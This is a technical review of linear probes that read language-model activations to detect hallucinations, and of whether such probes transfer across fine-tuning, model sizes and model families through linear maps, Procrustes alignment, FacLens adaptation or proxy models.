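Huq and colleagues' attention probe came last, which isn't surprising because they gave it seven numbers per layer, compared with 2,560 in the residual stream of a model like Qwen3-4B. This seven-number summary does worse than the residual stream for all four models on all three datasets, and on HaluBench and TRIVIA+ it is at best slightly better than wording alone. When every head is included, attention weights beat the residual stream in eight of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

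Even this comparison favours attention, because the larger attention summary covers every layer, while the residual-stream features come from only one. The target may also favour attention. When an answer depends on supplied documents, a model that attends little to them is more likely to be making something up. When the model recalls a fact stored in its weights, there is no document to attend to, so the same summaries may be much less useful.

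### Hybrid, quantised and mixture-of-experts models

The models in Huq and colleagues' set that depart from the standard transformer design differ from the others mostly in which layer is best to probe, not which component. Falcon-H1-Tiny-90M combines attention with Mamba, which carries information from token to token in a running summary. All three kinds of probe worked best at an earlier relative depth in this model than in any other. But it is also by far the smallest model, so its size could be the cause. OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct also had an unusually early best layer, although Huq and colleagues describe its design as standard.

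Falcon3-7B-1.58bit limits most of its weights to three possible values. Probes on attention weights worked best in its very early layers, while probes on the residual stream and MLP outputs worked best in the middle layers. Huq and colleagues suggest that this limit disturbs attention more than activations. Running the same probes on a full-precision copy would test this.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several alternative MLP blocks and sends each token to a few of them. The MLP output at one layer can therefore come from different blocks for different tokens, which might make it harder to read with a single linear probe. The residual stream has the same form as in any other transformer. Huq and colleagues list only one model as a mixture of experts, Phi-mini-MoE-Instruct. It reached 83% accuracy, between OLMo-3-7B-Instruct (81%) and Granite-3.1-8B-Instruct (88%), and they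 don't report it as an exception to the usual ranking of components.

The exception they report is the base version of OLMo-2-1B, an ordinary transformer, where MLP outputs gave slightly better results than the residual stream. In the instruction-tuned versions, the residual stream gave the best results. All the versions have the same architecture, so it can't explain the difference.

### A model that runs its layers four times

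A looped model passes each token through the same layers several times, so "layer 8" no longer identifies a single activation. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) probed the residual stream of Ouro, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times. One kind of probe compared finished candidate answers to the same question to pick the best one, which random choice would do 28% of the time.

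Four passes through 48 layers make 192 steps. Measuring relative depth in steps instead of layers makes it comparable to relative depth in an ordinary transformer.

| Pass | Steps completed at layer 8 | Share of all steps | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Second | 56 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Third | 104 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

By the third pass, the probe at layer 8 was as accurate as probes on the last layers. So a layer that would be too early in an ordinary model can work well in a looped model that has already run through its later layers. Kirin found the same rise in accuracy in four versions of Ouro, and probes trained on one version worked on the others without retraining. Probes also improved with more passes in Huginn, a looped model of a different design.

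Kirin then tested probes on other passes without retraining them. Probes trained on the first pass lost 0.11 to 0.21 in accuracy on the fourth, but probes trained on the fourth did nearly as well on the first as probes trained there, coming within 0.02 at layers 16 and 24. The direction is evidently much the same in both passes, but the signal is weaker in the first, so a probe trained there estimates the direction poorly. A frozen probe can therefore fail on another model because the signal was weak in the model it was trained on, even if the direction is the same in both.

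Another experiment, closer to factuality, probed the first 48 tokens of Ouro's reasoning on logic puzzles, before it had stated an answer. The probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. It may partly have detected how hard the question was. But when Kirin compared a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. A second language model, trained to make the same prediction from the text alone, did about as well, so the probe may be detecting little that isn't already in the text.

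### Do the same heads stay useful after tuning?

Attention heads selected on one model might also work for models trained further from it. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, tested this by scoring every head. They gave a model some context, a question, and an answer that was either faithful to the context or not, then trained a probe on each head at the answer's last token. A head's score is its probe's accuracy on held-out examples. Because the probes predict faithfulness to the given context, a head that helps recall stored facts could score poorly.

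Choi and colleagues compared scores in two language models, Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with scores in versions that other developers had trained to accept images as well. The scores correlated at 0.77 to 0.98 when both models in a pair were tested on examples from the same source, and at 0.51 to 0.64 when Vicuna and its descendants were tested on different datasets. Scores in Vicuna and Mistral-7B, an unrelated model, correlated at only 0.04 to 0.08.

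The drop from 0.77 or more to about 0.6 can't be attributed to further training alone, because the datasets changed too, and some contained images. Scoring Vicuna alone on two datasets would show how much of the drop comes from the data. If its two sets of scores correlated at only 0.6, further training would explain almost none of the drop.

A high correlation supports reusing the list of heads, but not the probes. Suppose four heads score 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50 in one model and 0.78, 0.72, 0.58 and 0.52 in its successor. The correlation is 0.99 and the heads rank in the same order. But Choi and colleagues trained new probes on each model, so the direction within each head could have rotated without affecting the scores.

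They also define a head in an unusual way. They took the vector after the output projection, which mixes all the heads, and cut it into pieces of equal length. For example, if two heads output single numbers a and b, the projection might produce a + b and a − b, so each piece would combine both heads. The correlations therefore show that the same pieces of the attention block's output stay informative within a family.

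To explain the inheritance, Choi and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance between different models' learned attention-head parameters. Averaged over layers and heads, it was about 0.03 between Vicuna and its descendants and about 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral.

The correlation within the family is unsurprising because the change there is small. The comparison with Mistral is less informative because the numbering of heads is arbitrary. Reordering Vicuna's heads, along with the matrices that connect them, would leave its behaviour unchanged but produce a large difference by this measure and destroy the correlation between scores. Mistral may well have equally useful heads in other positions, and aligning the two models recovered part of the correlation.

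Choi and colleagues add that the highest-scoring heads are mainly in the deeper layers, which further training changes least. In one descendant of Vicuna, 80% of the top 20 heads were in layers 10 to 31. But those are 22 of the model's 32 layers, so about 69% of randomly chosen heads would be there too.

### From a base model to its chat version

The main correlations involve descendants that take images as input. For instruction tuning, Choi and colleagues used scores from a base model to adjust its tuned version, scaling high-scoring components up and low-scoring ones down. The tuned model then judged whether answers from HaluEval were correct or invented.

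| Tuned model | Source of scores | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B | 34.9% | 37.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | 38.9% | 48.5% |

Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that tuned models inherit useful heads. But the reported precision and recall imply that the two kinds of answer were equally common, so guessing would score 50%. They also imply that Vicuna went from classifying about 21% of answers as positive to about 70%. The change may have mainly shifted which verdict the model gives more often. On TruthfulQA, where the model must answer from memory, scores from Llama-2-7B raised the truthfulness of its chat version from 56.4% to 56.9%, which is within the variation between runs.

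Liu and colleagues tested an unchanged probe more directly by fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-chat to judge whether answers were correct, then applying the probe they had trained before the fine-tuning. Accuracy on new tasks rose from 69.2% to 75.2% for logistic regression and from 70.5% to 74.5% for the mass-mean probe, so the heads and directions evidently remained useful. However, the old probe may have improved by detecting the verdicts that this fine-tuning taught the model to give. Ordinary instruction tuning might not have the same effect.

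Huq and colleagues got a less favourable result for retrieval decisions. In the OLMo-2-1B family, probes transferred well between the tuned versions, but not from the base model to a tuned version or back. A weak signal in the base model could explain why its probe failed on the tuned versions, as with the first pass through Ouro. It doesn't explain as easily why the tuned versions' probes failed on the base model, since Kirin's probes did transfer from the stronger signal to the weaker one. Tuning may have created a new direction, as it seems to have done for refusal in Du and colleagues' work. A shift in the probe scores could also lower accuracy, whichever model the probe was trained on.

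The probe's successful transfer between tuned versions may be based on fewer models than it seems. Huq and colleagues report identical figures for the versions after supervised fine-tuning and after preference training, both for all six prompting methods and for the probe. Either preference training changed almost nothing, or they tested the same model twice.

### One set of features for four model sizes

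Volodichev and colleagues went further and reused the whole feature choice. They selected features with Qwen3-4B on the training data of TRIVIA+, then used the same definitions for all four model sizes and all three datasets. They carried over three decisions:

- which seven summaries of the attention weights to use, out of 22 candidates
- how to pool the residual stream over the answer's tokens and compress it to 64 numbers
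- which nine summaries of the model's next-token probabilities to use, out of 224 candidates.

For each model and dataset, they retrained the classifier, refitted the scaling and compression, and chose the number of heads again. They picked the layer by a fixed rule instead of a search, using one about halfway through each model (layer 14 in the two smaller models and layer 18 in the two larger ones).

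The selection stayed fixed throughout, so the results don't directly measure how much reusing it reduced performance. If the selection suited only Qwen3-4B, that model should have an advantage over the others.

| Features and dataset | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven attention summaries, TRIVIA+ | 0.642 | 0.653 | 0.666 | 0.645 |
| Seven attention summaries, HaluBench | 0.627 | 0.636 | 0.652 | 0.660 |
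| Seven attention summaries, RAGTruth QA | 0.852 | 0.847 | 0.838 | 0.856 |
| Residual stream, TRIVIA+ | 0.775 | 0.786 | 0.807 | 0.804 |
| Residual stream, HaluBench | 0.792 | 0.824 | 0.846 | 0.846 |
| Residual stream, RAGTruth QA | 0.864 | 0.855 | 0.869 | 0.862 |

The 4B model has the highest AUROC on TRIVIA+ with both kinds of feature, but its lead over the 8B model is at most 0.021. On HaluBench the 8B model matches or beats the 4B model, and on RAGTruth QA the 4B model has the lowest score with attention summaries. Reuse therefore doesn't seem to have lowered AUROC much within this family, although a drop of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily go unnoticed because the test sets contain only 150 to 546 independent groups of examples.

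Volodichev and colleagues choose attention heads by their behaviour. They give each model a random sequence of tokens twice and measure how strongly each head, at a repeated token, attends to the token that followed it the first time. The heads that do this most strongly, called induction heads, supply the seven attention summaries. Researchers can repeat this ranking on any model with attention heads, without labelled answers, whereas Choi and colleagues' scores apply only to numbered positions in one model family.

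## Can a probe be carried to a model of another size or family?

A probe's weights refer to the coordinates of one model's activations, so they can't be used unchanged on a separately trained model. A researcher can translate them by running both models on the same texts and fitting a linear map between the activations. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, translated truthfulness and sentiment probes among three model families. The translated probes' advantage over guessing was 81% to 91% as large as that of the receiving model's own probes. Researchers can also keep the probe on its original model and run that model on the other model's output. This works without access to the other model's activations, but it reveals nothing about them.

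### Why the old weights don't fit

A probe can't run on activations of a different length, and even when the lengths match, the coordinates of separately trained models are unrelated. Activations can also differ in magnitude. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker read, the norm of an activation (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) is about 10 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and about 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B.

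*CHORD* (2026), a method for detecting hallucinations, pads every model's activations to 8,192 numbers before testing a detector from one model on another. This makes the activations the same length but doesn't make their coordinates correspond. *CHORD* also builds features from relations between activations, which is more promising. For example, the cosine similarity between two tokens' activations stays the same if a model's whole activation space rotates.

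### Translating the weights with a linear map

Call the old model A and the new model B. The researcher records both models' activations for many texts and looks for a matrix M and a vector b such that

h_A ≈ M h_B + b.

Least squares chooses the M and b that minimise

Σ ‖h_A − M h_B − b‖² + α‖M‖²,

where the sum runs over the texts and α is the same kind of penalty on large weights that Shrivastava and Holtzman used. Substituting the map into the old probe's score gives

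w·h_A + c ≈ (Mᵀw)·h_B + (w·b + c).

The new weights are therefore Mᵀw, the old weights multiplied by the transposed map, and the new constant is w·b + c. M has a row for each number in A's activations and a column for each number in B's, so Mᵀw has the right length for B. Transferring the probe this way requires no labels.

Suppose the activations of both models have two numbers, and the old probe has weights (2, 1) and no constant. Four texts give these results:

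| Text | Activation in A | Activation in B | Old probe on A | Old weights on B | Translated weights on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| True | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| False | (−1, 0) | (0, −2) | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| False | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | −1 | 2 | −1 |

The old weights misclassify two of the four texts in model B. For each text, A's first activation is half of B's second, and A's second is B's first with the sign reversed. Least squares without a penalty finds exactly this map, with rows (0, ½) and (−1, 0). Its transpose has rows (0, −1) and (½, 0), so the translated weights are (0 × 2 − 1 × 1, ½ × 2 + 0 × 1) = (−1, 1). Applied to B's activations, they reproduce all four of the scores from A.

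There is a shortcut that also helps explain what the translation does. If the rows of H_A and H_B are the two models' centred activations, the least-squares solution gives

Mᵀw = (H_BᵀH_B + αI)⁻¹ H_Bᵀ(H_A w).

H_A w is the list of the old probe's scores, so translating a probe is the same as training a new linear probe on model B with those scores as its labels. The new probe will copy the old one's mistakes, including any tendency to track what a user wants to hear.

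Steering directions need a different rule because a steering direction is a change in the activation. To carry one from A to B, we apply a map fitted from A to B, without a transpose. In the example, that map turns (2, 1) into (−1, 4), which is a different direction from the probe's (−1, 1).

### Orthogonal Procrustes

When both models use the same number of dimensions, a researcher can restrict the map to rotating or reflecting activations. Finding the best such map is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, whose solution is the matrix R with RᵀR = I that minimises Σ ‖h_A − R h_B‖² on centred activations.

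1. Since R doesn't change the length of any vector, minimising the distances is the same as maximising Σ h_A·(R h_B).
2. That sum equals the trace of RᵀC (the sum of its diagonal entries), where C = Σ h_A h_Bᵀ.
3. Singular value decomposition writes C as U S Vᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with no negative entries.
4. The trace is largest when R = U Vᵀ.

In the example, C has rows (0, 4) and (−2, 0), and R has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which is a quarter turn. The old weights become Rᵀw = (−1, 2) and give the four texts scores of 4, 1, −4 and −1. All four texts are classified correctly, but the probe now gives too much weight to the number that model B stretches. This could change the ranking of other texts.

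Choi and colleagues used Procrustes alignment to find out why scores for attention heads transfer within a model family but not from Vicuna-7B to Mistral-7B. They aligned the weights of trained probes, not the models' activations. Each model has 1,024 heads, each with its own 128-weight probe. They centred and normalised the two sets of weights, found a single rotation from Vicuna's set to Mistral's, and tested the rotated Vicuna probes on Mistral. The table shows how well the resulting head scores correlated with Mistral's own.

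| Comparison | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna and Mistral, before alignment | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Vicuna and Mistral, after alignment | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Same family, same source of examples | 0.77 to 0.98 | not reported |
| Same family, different datasets | 0.51 to 0.64 | not reported |

Choi and colleagues conclude that the weak correlation between families comes largely from misaligned representations. Alignment helps, but a correlation of 0.31 explains only about a tenth of the variation in head scores. The method still pairs heads by number, so a better pairing might give a higher correlation. But the rotation was fitted to Mistral's own trained probes, which may have exaggerated the improvement. The method also needs trained probes for both models, so it doesn't avoid the work of labelling data for the second.

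### Truthfulness probes across three families

Sadeghi and Becker's maps do not need labels. They used three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and read the last token at a layer about 44% of the way through each. They fitted the maps on 6,400 Wikipedia sentences, using each both in full and cut in half. They cut only between words, so the last token always belonged to the same word in all three models, even if the models split words differently.

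Their probe is the corrected mass-mean probe of Marks and Tegmark, with a constant added to the diagonal of the covariance matrix to keep the calculation stable when there are fewer examples than dimensions. They trained it on true and false answers from TruthfulQA and tested it on held-out questions. On the model it was trained on, its AUROC was 0.96 to 0.97. The uncorrected mean difference had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89 across truthfulness and sentiment.

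If the receiving model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.96, a translated probe that keeps 81% to 91% of the advantage over chance has an AUROC of about 0.87 to 0.92, a loss of roughly 0.04 to 0.09. The translated probes kept 65% to 79% of the separation between the classes. When Tsatsos moved probes for harmful requests from base models to their successors, the successor's own probe was ahead by at most 0.033 on the main dataset. The comparison is rough because the concepts differ, but moving a probe to another family seems to weaken it more than further training within one family does.

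The maps explained only 48% to 70% of the variance in activations for held-out Wikipedia text, and 13% to 47% for the TruthfulQA answers and reviews. A probe can still work with such an inaccurate map because only errors along the probe's own direction affect it. Fitting the map on unlabelled questions and answers would probably help, but Sadeghi and Becker excluded such texts so that the map couldn't adapt to the concepts they were testing.

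The translated mean difference was less reliable for steering, producing 44% to 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own direction. The maps may also cause part of that loss.

The twelve successful transfers involve only three models and two concepts, and the truthfulness probes were trained and tested on the same dataset. The AUROC figures also don't show whether a translated probe would need a new threshold.

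A further test used PopQA, a set of questions about more and less famous subjects. The probe read the end of each question and predicted whether any of six attempted answers would be correct. Translated probes kept 89% to 96% of the advantage over chance. The models agreed only moderately on which questions they couldn't answer, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 to 0.65 (1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance). However, the model declined to answer in 68% to 92% of the cases without a correct answer, so the probe was mostly predicting "I don't know" rather than mistakes.

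### From small models to large ones

Sadeghi and Becker's models have between 8 and 12 billion parameters, so we can't infer much about the effect of size from them. *VERS* (2026) covers a much wider range of sizes within the Qwen3 family, using maps between a 1.7B model and larger ones. It tested a steering direction that makes a model's reasoning shorter and less hesitant. After mapping, the direction worked at every size tested, up to 235 billion parameters, although its strength had to be tuned separately for each model.

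*VERS* uses one component to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. Both were trained on the 1.7B model, where the reconstruction captured 63% of the variance, compared with 33% to 39% on the 8B and 30B models when they were read through a map. Reconstructing a whole activation is much harder than finding one direction in it, so a truth probe might lose less when transferred.

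*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moves classification probes from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to a 160-million-parameter one, and moves steering vectors for the language of a reply from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also uses a small model's steering vectors in a larger one. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) does the same with Llama 3 models, but fits the map between models to the vectors that turn activations into next-token probabilities, so neither model has to process any text. These results make a shared linear structure plausible, but they mostly concern steering. Researchers have done little testing of how well a small model's truth probe works on a model many times larger.

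### FacLens: predicting errors from the question

*FacLens* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapts a probe to a new model without pairing the two models' activations text by text. The probe reads the middle-layer activation at the last token of a question, inside the chat template, and predicts whether the model will answer wrongly. A small neural network turns the activation into features, which a linear classifier uses to make the prediction. To label the questions, Wang and colleagues had each model answer them and counted an answer as wrong if it didn't contain an accepted one.

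The table gives the AUROC of probes trained and tested on the same model. The last column shows how often the model was wrong on PopQA.

| Model | PopQA | EntityQuestions | Natural Questions | Wrong on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.887 | 0.856 | 0.695 | 74.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.865 | 0.850 | 0.689 | 65.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.874 | 0.854 | 0.714 | 73.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 0.903 | 0.864 | 0.716 | 86.2% |

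Asking the models whether they knew the answer gave an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.75. The probes are clearly better on the two template-based datasets but less impressive on Natural Questions, whose questions came from real users.

Applying a probe directly to another model gave results that Wang and colleagues call unsatisfactory. They then retrained it with two goals at once. The probe still had to predict the old model's labels, but its features also had to have a similar distribution for both models. Their measure of the difference between the distributions is the maximum mean discrepancy. In its linear form, which tended to work better than the alternative they tried, it reduces to

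‖z̄_A − z̄_B‖²,

the squared distance between the two models' average features. The new model supplies activations for the questions but no answers or labels. If its activations have a different length, an extra linear layer converts them. Wang and colleagues report that the adapted probes worked well on the new models, and better between models of similar size.

Matching averages can make a feature worse when the models have different error rates. Suppose a feature is 1 for every question a model gets wrong and 0 otherwise. On PopQA, its average should be 0.655 for Llama-3-8B and 0.862 for Qwen2-1.5B, so forcing the averages to match would degrade a perfect feature. This may be partly why transfer works better between similar models, whose error rates are often closer.

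Wang and colleagues justify the method by showing that one probe trained on labelled data from all four models does about as well as four separate probes. They infer that activations relate to errors in the same way in all four models. But a neural-network probe could learn to distinguish the models by their activations and apply a different rule to each. If the models' activations don't overlap, the combined probe could match the separate ones even if the four rules had nothing in common.

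A transferred probe might also succeed by detecting questions about obscure subjects, which most models get wrong. On PopQA, the subject's popularity alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.79. A good test would use only questions that one model answers correctly and the other doesn't, because a probe that merely detects difficulty would fail on them.

### Letting another model read the text

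Proxy detection avoids translating the probe between models. A small open model, the proxy, processes the finished text, and the probe uses the proxy's activations. The text can therefore come from a closed model whose activations are inaccessible.

Probes carry over surprisingly well to other models. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tests probes on five models and finds that a probe's AUROC on text from another model is usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on text from its own model. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) finds that, on trivia questions, the size of the model reading the answer appears to matter more than whether that model also wrote it. Much of what these probes detect must therefore be available to any capable model that reads the text.

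Proxies suit tasks where the evidence is in the prompt. In *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), a linear probe on Gemma-2-9B detects sentences that a document doesn't support, and loses little accuracy when moved from one set of news articles to another. Volodichev and colleagues compared their Qwen3 proxies with nine language models, each with 4 to 9 billion parameters, that judged the answers directly. Their 4B proxy had a higher F1 score than the best judge on two of three datasets. Their 0.6B proxy had a higher score than that judge on the third dataset and trailed it by at most 0.03 on the other two.

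Some of this success can come from the wording of the answers. A classifier given only the words of the answer reached an AUROC of 0.84 on HaluBench before Volodichev and colleagues filtered the dataset.

The main limitation is that the proxy can use only the text it is given and what it learned in training. If one model has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia and another guesses it, both may write the same sentence, and the proxy will give both the same score. For the same reason, it can't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake in identical words. A small proxy may also flag a true but obscure claim or accept a misconception that it shares with the model that wrote the text.

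Training on labels from a model's own answers can recover some information about that model without using its activations. Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings*, asked models yes-or-no questions about facts. They then trained a linear layer on text embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning) to predict which questions each model would get right. For GPT-4o-mini, the best embedding model had an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B's activations, and 0.83 on another, compared with 0.80. The method failed on Llama-3.3-70B, whose own answers were close to random. Even when the method works, it predicts what a model generally knows, not what happened inside the model during a particular answer.

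### What each method costs

Training a probe takes little time once the labels exist. Wang and colleagues recorded Llama-2's activations for the PopQA questions in 72 seconds, and each pass through the training data took 0.012 seconds. Generating and grading answers takes most of the time.

| Method | What the new model must provide | New labels | Cost of checking an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated probe | activations on unlabelled texts | none | one weighted sum |
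| *FacLens* adaptation | activations on unlabelled questions | none | one small network |
| New probe on statements | activations on labelled statements | none, if a labelled set exists | one weighted sum |
| New probe on the model's own answers | answers and activations | a grade for each answer | one weighted sum |
| Existing probe on a proxy | text only | none | a run of the proxy |

For plain statements, a map is rarely worth fitting, because a researcher can train a new probe directly on an existing labelled set. Fitting a map requires running both models, often on more texts, and Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that the translated probe will be worse.

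A map could save much more work when the probe's target is the correctness of a model's own answers, because it avoids generating and grading a new set. But the old labels are also least suitable in this case, since they describe another model's mistakes. Testing the translated probe would still require some graded answers from the new model. A map is most attractive when the new model's activations are accessible and the old labels were expensive or are no longer available, for example because specialists graded confidential material.
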